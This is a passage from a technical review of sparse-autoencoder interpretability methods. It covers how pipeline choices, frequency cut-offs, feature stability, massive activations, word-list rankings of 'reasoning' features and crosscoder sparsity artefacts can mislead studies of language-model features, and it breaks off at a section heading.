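An automated score depends on many choices besides the SAE. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied four of them: the collection of text, the passages drawn from it, the language model that writes the description, and the wording of the description. It tested SAEs from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B using simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Simulation produces the usual explanation score. Detection has a language model sort passages into activating and non-activating, and purity measures whether a feature's strongest activations all fit the description.

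For each choice, the researchers calculated the reliability of the scores, the same ratio that determines regression to the mean. A value near 0 means that a feature's score under one condition says nothing about its score under another. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
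| Passages drawn | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The row for passages is the most worrying, because few people would expect the choice of passages to matter. In each of five draws, the researchers picked ten passages at random from the 100 that most activated a feature, then had a new description written and scored. For simulation and purity, the scores from different draws were essentially unrelated.

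This makes it risky to pick showcase features by score. Detection scores on Pythia-160M averaged about 0.67. With a reliability of 0.18, a feature that scores 0.95 has an expected score over many draws of only

$$0.67 + 0.18 \times (0.95 - 0.67) \approx 0.72$$

van der Ben and colleagues also compared the ten top-scoring features from different draws. For simulation, detection and purity, the lists overlapped about as much as random lists would, or less. Two random lists of ten from 250 features share 0.4 features on average.

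Reliability can be low even when the scores contain little noise, because a little is enough to scramble the order of features that are about equally interpretable. Ranking such features would be pointless, but their average score could still be sound. The average detection score varied little across four collections of text, from 0.655 to 0.688. The average simulation score varied more, from 0.567 to 0.705, which is enough to mislead someone comparing two papers that used different text.

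The type of SAE made much less difference than the pipeline. For simulation on Pythia-160M, which passages were drawn accounted for 59% of the variance, and the SAE's design for less than 7%. The SAE's design mattered most for detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 11% and the collection of text for 50%. These shares are approximate because the researchers didn't test every combination of choices. They also used only one layer per model and one scoring model.

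The findings also matter for the comparison between trained and random transformers, because Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing. Van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing unreliable under every change they tried, including a rewording that kept the meaning. Averaging over 100 features removes much of the random error, so noise alone probably doesn't explain why trained and random models scored alike. But a test whose results change with wording may miss real differences in what the features represent.

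A feature that responds to program code may deserve a lower score on Wikipedia, so not all of the variation between text collections is error. However, specialisation is less likely to explain why scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text.

Whether a feature can be scored at all also depends on the text. van der Ben and colleagues drew 300 random features from the Pythia SAE and ran 10,000 short passages from each of four text collections through the model. At least one passage activated 258 of the features on the Pile, 236 on C4, 223 on program code and 215 on Wikipedia. Only 190 were active in all four collections, and 121 had ten activating passages in each. For Apertus-8B, they had to start with 2,000 candidates to get about 250 active features.

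A random draw followed by a filter like this is no longer a random sample of the dictionary. Suppose 80% of the 121 scored features (97) passed an interpretability test. The share of the original 300 that would pass could then be anywhere from 32%, if all 179 unscored features failed, to 92%, if they all passed.

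## Rare, common and high-impact features

Requiring a minimum number of activating passages removes the rarest features first. Activation frequency varies so much within a dictionary that this cut-off can determine much of what a study finds. Studying only one frequency band, or only the features with the largest effects, can do the same.

### How frequency cut-offs change the population

In one common design, the TopK SAE, the average activation frequency follows from two settings. The SAE keeps the $k$ strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero, so with $F$ features in the dictionary,

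$$\text{average activation frequency} \approx \frac{k}{F}$$

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used 64 and 16,384 for GPT-2, a ratio of about 0.4%. Jedryszek and Crook used 256 and 2,048 for Boltz-1, a ratio of 12.5%. A feature that is rare for the Boltz-1 dictionary could therefore be common by GPT-2 standards.

Individual features vary widely around the average. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a feature linked to tokens starting with "R" is active on 16% of tokens, and one linked to tokens starting with "Br" is active on 0.6% (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*).

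The same cut-off can remove different shares of two dictionaries. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* counts a feature as alive only if it is active on more than about 0.09% of tokens. That keeps 2,962 of 3,072 features (96%) for GPT-2 but only 5,098 of 14,336 (36%) for Qwen-2.5-7B. A random sample of the remaining features therefore represents almost the whole GPT-2 dictionary but only about a third of the Qwen one.

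### Three designs for one question about Boltz-1

Jedryszek and Crook asked whether stable features, which reappear after retraining, are more likely to be interpretable. If they are, researchers could save money by having a language model judge only the stable ones.

They first compared the most and least stable features, matching the two groups on activation frequency, and found no difference in interpretability. Matching on frequency is a sensible control because frequency could affect both stability and interpretability. But matching can only use frequencies at which both groups have features, and here that restricted the comparison to a high-frequency band where almost nothing was interpretable. If only 1% of the features in a band can pass a test, there is almost no variation in interpretability for stability to predict.

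A broader sample did show a correlation, but features for single amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, partly accounted for it. These features are both stable and easy to interpret. A related analysis shows how much they matter. For each of 35 annotated concepts in each of 21 layers, the researchers took the feature that detected the concept best:

| Type of concept | Average detection score (F1) | Share that recur across training runs |
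|---|---|---|
| Amino-acid identity | 0.84 | 56% |
| Local shape of the protein chain | 0.67 | 16% |
| Biological function | 0.21 | 15% |

Across all 735 features, stability and detection score had a rank correlation of 0.51. Within each type of concept it was only 0.09 to 0.19, so most of the overall correlation came from differences between the types.

The researchers then stratified by frequency. They scored 12,204 features against 15 annotated concepts that excluded amino-acid identity, and found that stability helped most at lower frequencies, so they ran the expensive language-model test on features between the 20th and 60th percentiles. They drew 50 features from each of three bands in this range. Because the bands contained equal numbers of features, the raw average needs no reweighting, apart from any distortion caused by the screening step, which left 141 features. The pass rate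 was 53% among stable features and 6.5% (8 of 124) among the rest.

### What the chosen band can support

The p-value for that difference is 0.000008, which assumes that the researchers would have run the same test whatever they had seen earlier. But they had already tried two other designs and then looked for a band where stability helped. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because the p-value stays below 0.001 even when multiplied by 100, a crude allowance for 100 separate attempts.

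The size of the effect is less certain. In the test against annotated concepts, the researchers calculated a lift: the share of stable features that counted as interpretable, divided by the share among all features in the same band. It was 1.97 in the chosen band but only 1.47 across all frequencies. Where it disappears depends on whether the percentiles pool all the layers or treat each layer separately:

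| Frequency percentile | Lift, layers pooled | Lift, each layer separately |
|---|---|---|
| 20th to 60th | 1.97 | 1.72 |
| 60th to 80th | 1.08 | 1.44–1.47 |
| Top fifth | 1.03 | 0.97–1.02 |

Stratifying by frequency also did not correct for the judge's heavy reliance on amino-acid identity. When the researchers ranked features by how consistently they fired on a single amino acid, the top 17 included 12 of the 17 features that passed, while the 17 most stable features included 9 of them. Stability did not add significant information once this consistency was known (p = 0.06). The researchers thought of the consistency measure after seeing the results for the same 141 features, so it also needs to be tested on a fresh sample.

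The study therefore supports only the claim that, among lower-frequency features in one layer of Boltz-1, stable ones pass this judge's test more often. The overall pass rate of 12% doesn't apply to the rest of the dictionary, and it depends on a strict pass mark. If features only had to do significantly better than guessing, 61 of the 141 (43%) would have passed. The comparison of 53% against 6.5% may also overstate how much stability helps, which readers can tell only because Jedryszek and Crook disclose their earlier designs and warn that they chose the band knowing where stability helped. To measure the effect, researchers would need to fix the band in advance and test new features.

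A null result can also come from a broken test. When the researchers limited the judge to 16 tokens per answer, it scored 17% on 20 features known to detect amino acids, where guessing would score 20%. With a limit of 512 tokens, it scored 97%. Testing the judge on features with known meanings is an easy way to catch such a fault before concluding that a band contains nothing interpretable.

### Dense features

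Dense features are at the other extreme. Sun and colleagues define them as features active on more than 10% of tokens. They are hard to describe from the text that activates them, and many researchers suspected they were artefacts of training. Some researchers added penalties to the training objective to get rid of them.

To test this, Sun and colleagues removed all the directions covered by an SAE's dense features from Gemma 2 2B's activations, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the dense features reflect something in the model's activations.

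Many very common features come in opposing pairs. A feature's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent both directions along a line. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. Counting dictionary entries therefore counts each pair as two features, although the pair represents a single quantity.

The researchers identified several functions of dense features. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, and others respond to nouns, verbs and other content words. In the model's final layer, 21 dense features, a fifth of the dense features in that layer, raise or lower the probability of tokens starting with a particular letter. The layer therefore has about 105 dense features, only 0.6% of the dictionary. But since each is active on more than 10% of tokens, more than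 ten are active on an average token. Dropping them barely changes the number of features but removes a good deal of the activity.

Other dense features seem to change their meaning from text to text. In one article, a pair of opposing features separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. The researchers steered the model towards one feature or the other and asked a judge which feature's examples the new text resembled. The judge was unsure 4% of the time when the examples came from the same article, and 71% of the time when they came from other articles. An automated description based on many texts will therefore tend to be vague, and a low explanation score doesn't prove that such a feature has no function.

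Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features. The retraining experiment is good evidence against dismissing dense features as a group, but it can't show that any particular one is meaningful.

### Features that reappear across training runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much an SAE's features depend on its random initialization. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the initialization. They then paired the features of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder and once using the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this measure, 42% of features were shared for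 Pythia-160M and 30% for a larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

How often a feature fires is a poor guide to whether it recurs across SAEs. In Paulo and Belrose's data, the most frequent features appeared in every SAE and the rarest in only one, but between these extremes many unshared features fired more often than shared ones.

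Unshared features can also have good descriptions. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but the feature paired with it in the second SAE was almost unrelated. Paulo and Belrose picked examples like this for having a high score in one SAE and a low score in the other, so the examples show that such features exist but not how common they are. On average, features found in more SAEs were easier to interpret.

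Gerasimov and colleagues estimated stability more precisely by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%.

They used a different frequency control from the first Boltz-1 design. They drew features at random from each group, then switched off four unstable features for every stable one. The unstable set was therefore active more often in total:

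$$4 \times 0.18\% = 0.72\% \quad \text{against} \quad 1 \times 0.44\% = 0.44\%$$

Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The researchers could sample each group at every frequency because they balanced the groups' total activity. The Boltz-1 comparison had instead matched individual features, which limited it to one frequency band.

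Selecting for stability also changes what kind of feature a researcher sees, and the direction of the change depends on the model. In GPT-2, "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable group and 32% of the stable group. Choosing stable features in GPT-2 therefore favours phrases and grammar over fragments of words. In Boltz-1, it favoured simple amino-acid detectors, keeping 6 of 7 features that responded broadly to one kind of amino acid but only 3 of 10 that responded to it in specific contexts.

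A feature can be unstable without being noise. Two people can describe positions on the same map with different pairs of axes, one using north and east, the other north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in unstable features, which seldom recurred individually but as a group covered much the same directions in every run. In artificial data, 80 features with generic directions reappeared almost every time, while 20 features confined to a single plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Jedryszek and Crook tested whether this explained their five unstable features for zinc binding and an enzyme motif, but found no evidence of a shared set of directions.

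Stability also distinguishes trained models from random ones, which automated scores had not done reliably. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply.

More training data makes features more stable, but only up to a point. The share of unstable features in GPT-2 fell early in training and levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design, the share of features with a close match in the reference rose from 2.2% after 5 million tokens to 28.9% after 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference's with these smaller amounts of data, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that individual features will recur.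 Two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens could also differ, so 100% isn't a realistic ceiling for these percentages.

Ghosh and colleagues also found that the choice of training activations affects how interpretable the features look. When they picked activations that were far apart from one another, rather than at random, the sample over-represented unusually large ones. Automated interpretability scores were higher in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was generally worse. A high average score can therefore come from a dictionary trained on unrepresentative activity.

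### Features with the largest ablation effects

The random samples of GPT-2 features suggest that stable features matter more, but ranking the features by ablation effect seems to show the opposite. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large activation values that occur in a few dimensions and at a few token positions. They help the model direct attention to certain tokens. Because they are so large, one direction can account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer. An SAE trained to reduce squared error has to reconstruct this direction accurately, but it can do so in infinitely many ways.

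Suppose the dominant direction is $\mathbf{v}$ and its strength on some token is $a$. Choose any perpendicular direction $\mathbf{u}$ and an angle $\theta$ below 90°, and give two features the directions

$$\mathbf{d}_{+} = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} + \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_{-} = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} - \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}$$

If both have an activation of $a / (2\cos\theta)$, the sideways parts cancel and the sum is exactly right:

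$$\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\left(\mathbf{d}_{+} + \mathbf{d}_{-}\right) = a\mathbf{v}$$

Another training run can use a different $\mathbf{u}$ and reconstruct the activation equally well with features that don't match these. A single feature along $\mathbf{v}$ would also work, but TopK training doesn't favour it because TopK limits how many features are active, not how strongly they activate.

This arrangement makes each feature look more important than it is. Removing one of the two leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, with a squared error of

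$$\frac{a^2}{4\cos^2\theta}$$

At an angle of 75° this is about $3.7a^2$. Ablating both features removes the dominant direction entirely, but the squared error is only $a^2$. Ablating one feature therefore produces almost four times the squared error of ablating both.

Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers removed only the part of each top feature's contribution that was perpendicular to the dominant direction. In four models, this reproduced 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole feature. In the second, they added a penalty on the total strength of the activations, which is larger for a cancelling pair than for a single aligned feature. The share of GPT-2's top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while reconstruction error and the number of active features changed by less than 1%.

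For an existing SAE, the proposed fix is to exclude features from the ranking if their squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is above 0.01. The table gives the share of features that recurred in another run.

| Model | Variance along dominant direction | All live features | Original top 50 | Top 50 after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% |
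| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

The two Gemma models did not have the problem, which fits the explanation because the dominant direction accounts for less of their variance. Even in the affected models, only the very top of the ranking is misleading. Across all features, importance and reproducibility are weakly positively correlated, at 0.11 to 0.19. In GPT-2, 5.5% of the top 50 features recur, compared with 60.1% of the top 300. This reconciles the ranking with the random draws, in which the few unusual features at the top had little influence.

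Some of the improvement comes from the rule itself, which excludes a group of features already known to recur rarely. It also excludes the occasional feature that points almost straight along the dominant direction, though such features recur in every run. A better test is whether the new top 50 features are more useful for another task. The researchers picked five features from each list and tried to use them to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed, but not when another noun changed. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the success rate was 0% with the original lists and 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% respectively with the corrected lists. In Gemma-2-2B it stayed at 64–65%.

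Researchers who can retrain the SAE can instead remove the dominant direction from the activations before training and add it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recurred to between 73% and 99.5%. It also reduced the error outside the dominant direction, which can be large even when the usual measure of reconstruction looks good. For example, the standard Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs explained 99.96% of all variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

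The ablation method also matters. Setting a feature to zero breaks the cancellation completely. When each non-zero activation was instead replaced with another non-zero value from the same feature, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred without any other correction. In Pythia-1.4B the figure was only 27.5%, so changing the ablation method can't reliably replace excluding these features.

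## Features chosen because they differ between two conditions

When researchers select features by comparing two datasets or models, the two nearly always differ in more ways than the one they want to study, and any of these differences can put a feature at the top of the list. Training can also distort the quantity used to rank the features, much as massive activations distorted rankings by ablation effect. Both problems have affected attempts to find the features behind reasoning and the features a model gains when it becomes a chat assistant.

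### ReasonScore

A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps, called a trace, before it answers. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for the features behind this behaviour in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, an open reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. Reasoning models often use words like "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively", which people also use when they think aloud. The researchers hypothesised that these words mark when the model is reasoning internally.

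To build a word list, they compared DeepSeek-R1's traces with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems and looked for words that were much more frequent in the traces. They dropped words that are very common in books and chose ten of the rest by hand. They then scored all 65,536 features in an SAE by how much of their activity falls near those ten words:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\,H_i^{\,0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{away}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{away}}}$$

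Here $\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ is the feature's average activation on tokens near a listed word (from two tokens before it to three after), and $\mu_i^{\text{away}}$ is its average on all other tokens. Dividing by the sum over all features turns each average into a share of the total. $H_i$ is 0 if the feature is active near only one of the ten words and 1 if it is equally active near all of them.

A feature that is equally active near two of the words has an $H_i$ of log 2 / log 10, or about 0.30, which reduces the first term to 43% of its size. If the feature is equally active near five of the words, the term keeps 78% of its size. The formula therefore penalises a feature that detects a single word more than one that detects several words on the list.

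The researchers kept the 200 highest-scoring features, about 0.3% of the dictionary, and examined each by hand. They judged that 46 matched moments of uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

### Effects on benchmark scores

Galichin and colleagues next amplified features one at a time while the model solved problems. They first tried all 46 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4 points. The researchers took the nine best, plus one that shortened the traces, and tested them on two more benchmarks as well: AIME 2024, which is competition mathematics, and GPQA Diamond, which is graduate-level science. They published scores for seven of the ten. This table shows three of the seven, with the average length of the trace in thousands of tokens:

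| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

For six of the seven features, steering raised the model's scores on all three benchmarks. Some of the gain on MATH-500 is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers had picked all but one of the features for their MATH-500 results. They didn't use the other two benchmarks to choose features, but the gains there are small in absolute terms. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the largest gain, 13.4 points, means four more problems solved. All seven features share one unsteered baseline, and if that run scored low by chance, every feature would look helpful. Amplifying randomly chosen features by the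 same amount would be a better comparison.

The effect on length is clearer. Feature 16778 lengthened traces by 14–21%, and feature 3942 shortened them by 10–15%. But longer traces can't explain all the gains, since feature 61104 had the best AIME result and slightly shorter traces on every benchmark.

### Why a word list finds word detectors

A feature that only recognised several of the ten words would get a high ReasonScore, but one that tracked reasoning throughout a trace would not. The 10 million tokens in the scoring data all came from reasoning problems and traces, so most of the tokens away from the listed words are also part of the reasoning. Suppose a feature is active whenever the model works through a problem, and accounts for 0.1% of all activity both near the words and away from them. Its score is 0.1% times $H_i^{\,0.7}$, minus 0.1%, which can't be above zero.

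The dictionary may favour word detectors even before anyone ranks it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, illustrate this with a simplified activation:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait". The term $\mathbf{g}$ is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, spread at random over many perpendicular directions. An SAE with a penalty on total activation shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero.

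Suppose $a = b = 1$, $\mathbf{g}$ spans 100 directions, and the penalty shrinks each coefficient by 0.2. The cue keeps 0.8 of its strength, or 64% of its squared size. The varying part starts with the same squared size on average, but each of its 100 coefficients is typically only about 0.1, so the penalty sets most of them to zero and leaves about 1% of the squared size. Real activations are messier, but the example shows how an SAE could keep a feature for "wait" and lose most of what distinguishes one line of reasoning from another.

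### Injecting words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues tested candidate reasoning features in six open models. They ran 22 configurations, which differed in the model, the layer, the reasoning text or the ranking method. In most of them they ranked features by Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean on reasoning text} - \text{mean on ordinary text}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

Ma and colleagues took the top 100 features in almost every configuration. These are not the features that Galichin and colleagues selected, although both groups used the same SAE for the DeepSeek model.

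Even the top features separated reasoning text from ordinary text only moderately. In one configuration, Ma and colleagues ranked features by how often a random reasoning passage activates them more than a random ordinary passage does. The top 100 averaged 67%, where chance is 50%.

For each candidate feature, the researchers found the tokens that activated it most strongly in reasoning text and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. In the simplest version, they added three tokens to a 64-token passage. They tried eight ways of inserting tokens, including pairs and triples, and recorded the largest effect. They called an increase in activation strong if $d$ was at least 0.8 and treated anything below 0.2 as no effect.

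In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded at least weakly. (The first version of the paper, from January 2026, had 20 configurations and a range of 59% to 94%.) Pooling the layers and both collections of reasoning text gives these results for each model:

| Model | Strong effect | Moderate or weak effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.2% | 29.8% | 17.0% |
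| Gemma 3 12B | 37.3% | 29.7% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 35.5% | 32.5% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 43.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.7% | 37.6% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5% | 48.0% | 50.5% |

The weak effects are unlikely to be noise, because each comparison used 500 passages with inserted tokens and 500 without. But a feature with a weak effect may also respond to other things, and nearly all the effects in the Gemma 2 models were moderate or weak.

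The averages can also overstate how closely inserting a few words reproduces the activation found on reasoning text. In one Gemma 3 12B configuration, the inserted tokens raised the mean activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 found on reasoning text. The median rose only from 26.2 to 68.5, compared with 144.2 on reasoning text.

A more basic problem is that Ma and colleagues report no baseline figures for randomly chosen features. Almost any feature should become more active when the tokens that most activate it are inserted, so their results don't show that candidate reasoning features depend on particular words more than other features do. The results still show that a high ranking is weak evidence of reasoning, since a few words can produce the same kind of difference.

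The ranking depended heavily on the choice of reasoning text. One collection consisted of difficult mathematics problems and the other of general questions. For the same Gemma 3 model and layer, the two top-100 lists shared only 11 to 32 features. Two random lists would share fewer than one on average, so chance doesn't explain the overlap, but a feature for reasoning in general should be on both lists.

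### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues then took, for each configuration, up to 20 features that had not responded to inserted tokens. They used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to propose what each feature detects, based on reasoning passages that activated it. The model then wrote passages that fitted the proposal but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased the original passages.

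A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as one if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and stopped early if it found three counterexamples of each kind.

One feature was active on passages in which the writer plans how to answer a question. It was also strongly active on directions for tourists crossing a jungle to reach a temple, which used the same construction of a purpose followed by "first" and then "need to". Another feature was active on advice about packing china, apparently because of the words "separately" and "individually".

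None of the 248 features from the main configurations or the 126 from the other eight qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. This is strong evidence against the features only if a real reasoning feature could have passed. Running the procedure on features with well-established meanings, the kind of check that revealed Jedryszek and Crook's faulty judge, would show whether any feature can pass ten rounds of attempts to refute its interpretation.

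Some of the paraphrases seem to remove the reasoning along with the wording. In one example, the original text shows a writer deciding which areas of AI research to consider, but the paraphrase only describes current trends. A feature that tracked deliberation should be inactive on that paraphrase. Other paraphrases are fairer because they keep the reasoning, such as one that still includes the calculation of how many stickers Jane has left after giving away four of seven.

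The model was also only reading these passages. A feature that is active when a model solves a problem might stay inactive when it reads someone else's solution, in which case it would fail this test. The original ranking has the same weakness, because it used activations on existing text.

### What the steering evidence still supports

Ma and colleagues also amplified the top three features in one Gemma 3 12B configuration. They describe the results as minimal changes or degradations in accuracy, but some of the drops were large. Amplifying one feature lowered the GPQA score from 37.9% to 13.6%. Random guessing among the four answers would score 25%, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Amplifying another feature reduced the number of AIME problems solved from eight to three.

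Galichin and colleagues mostly reported gains. The two studies used different models and features, but they also selected features differently. Galichin and colleagues tried 46 features and continued with the nine that helped most, while Ma and colleagues took the top three by $d$ without checking their effects first.

Higher accuracy from steering a feature wouldn't prove that the feature represents reasoning. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work that raised accuracy on competition mathematics by replacing the marker that ends a model's thinking with the word "wait". A feature that only makes "wait" more likely could raise accuracy in the same way, with the rest of the model doing the extra reasoning. The steering results therefore support the narrower claim that some of these features change how long the model reasons and may sometimes improve its answers. That may be enough for someone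 who only wants to control the model, though choosing features for their effect on the output would make more sense.

Another experiment by Galichin and colleagues gives better evidence that the 46 features are more than word detectors. They trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no reasoning training, and then trained the SAE further on different combinations of model and text. They counted one of the 46 features as present if the resulting SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

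| Model | Text | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|---|
| Base | General | 0% |
| Reasoning | General | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning traces | 4% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning traces | 51–60% |

"Perhaps" and "however" occur just as often when the base model reads the traces, so if the features only recognised words, more than 4% of them should have appeared. But reasoning training could also change the direction that represents a word, for example because "wait" now predicts a change of approach. The experiment shows that training altered these directions, but not what they compute. The comparison also favours the last row, because the 46 features came from an SAE for that same combination of model and text.

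### Chat-only features in a crosscoder

Comparing separately trained SAEs is difficult because their features often fail to match even when the model is the same. A crosscoder avoids this by using one dictionary for two models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B and the chat model that Google made from it. Each feature has a single activation $f_j$ but a separate direction for each model:

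$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}}, \qquad \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}}$$

If a feature is useful only for reconstructing the chat model, the length of its base direction should shrink to almost zero. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, used this to identify features that exist in only one of the models. Minder and colleagues called a feature chat-only if its base direction was at most about a fifth as long as its chat direction. In a crosscoder of the original design, 3,176 features met this condition.

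Features that the base model lacks will have short base directions, but a short base direction alone doesn't prove that a feature is missing from the base model.

### How the L1 penalty creates false positives

The original design keeps most features inactive by means of an L1 penalty, which charges each feature for its activation multiplied by the lengths of its two directions:

$$\lambda f_j\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

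One problem that follows is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the feature's activation is 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.3. A base direction of length $r$ adds this to the training loss:

$$(0.1 - r)^2 + 0.3r$$

The base direction's loss is lowest at length $r = 0$, because any greater length increases the penalty more than it reduces the error. The chat direction's loss is $(1 - r)^2 + 0.3r$, which is lowest at $r = 0.85$. The feature therefore looks chat-only even though the base model has a weak version of the concept.

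The other problem, latent decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. A shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model has a total length of 2. The crosscoder could instead learn a chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with one direction of length 1, that are active on the same tokens. Their total length is also 2, and they reconstruct both models as well as the shared feature does, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this whose two features point in exactly the same direction.

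### Latent Scaling

To detect these false positives, Minder and colleagues measured how much of a chat-only feature was present in the base model after all. Their method, Latent Scaling, finds the multiple $\beta$ of the feature's contribution that best fits some target $\mathbf{y}$:

$$\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{y}_i\right\|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

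$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{y}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

A large $\beta$ indicates complete shrinkage if $\mathbf{y}$ is the base model's reconstruction error, because the crosscoder failed to reconstruct something this feature could have explained. If $\mathbf{y}$ is instead the base model's reconstruction, it indicates latent decoupling, because other features supply the same content. In each case, the researchers divided the base model's $\beta$ by the chat model's.

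For example, suppose the chat direction has length 1 and the feature is active on two tokens, with activations of 2 and 1. Along that direction, the base model's errors on the two tokens are 0.9 and 0.2. Then

$$\beta = \frac{2 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.2}{2^2 + 1^2} = 0.4$$

For the chat model, the calculation leaves the feature's own contribution in the error, so $\beta$ is about 1 and the ratio is 0.4. Although the crosscoder assigned the feature no direction in the base model, that model therefore contains it at about 40% of its strength in the chat model.

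Minder and colleagues called a feature chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5. The example fails the first condition. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features also failed at least one condition. Some had error ratios as high as about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as features that both models clearly share. The researchers found similar problems in another team's crosscoder and in models from the Llama 3 family.

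### What a BatchTopK crosscoder found

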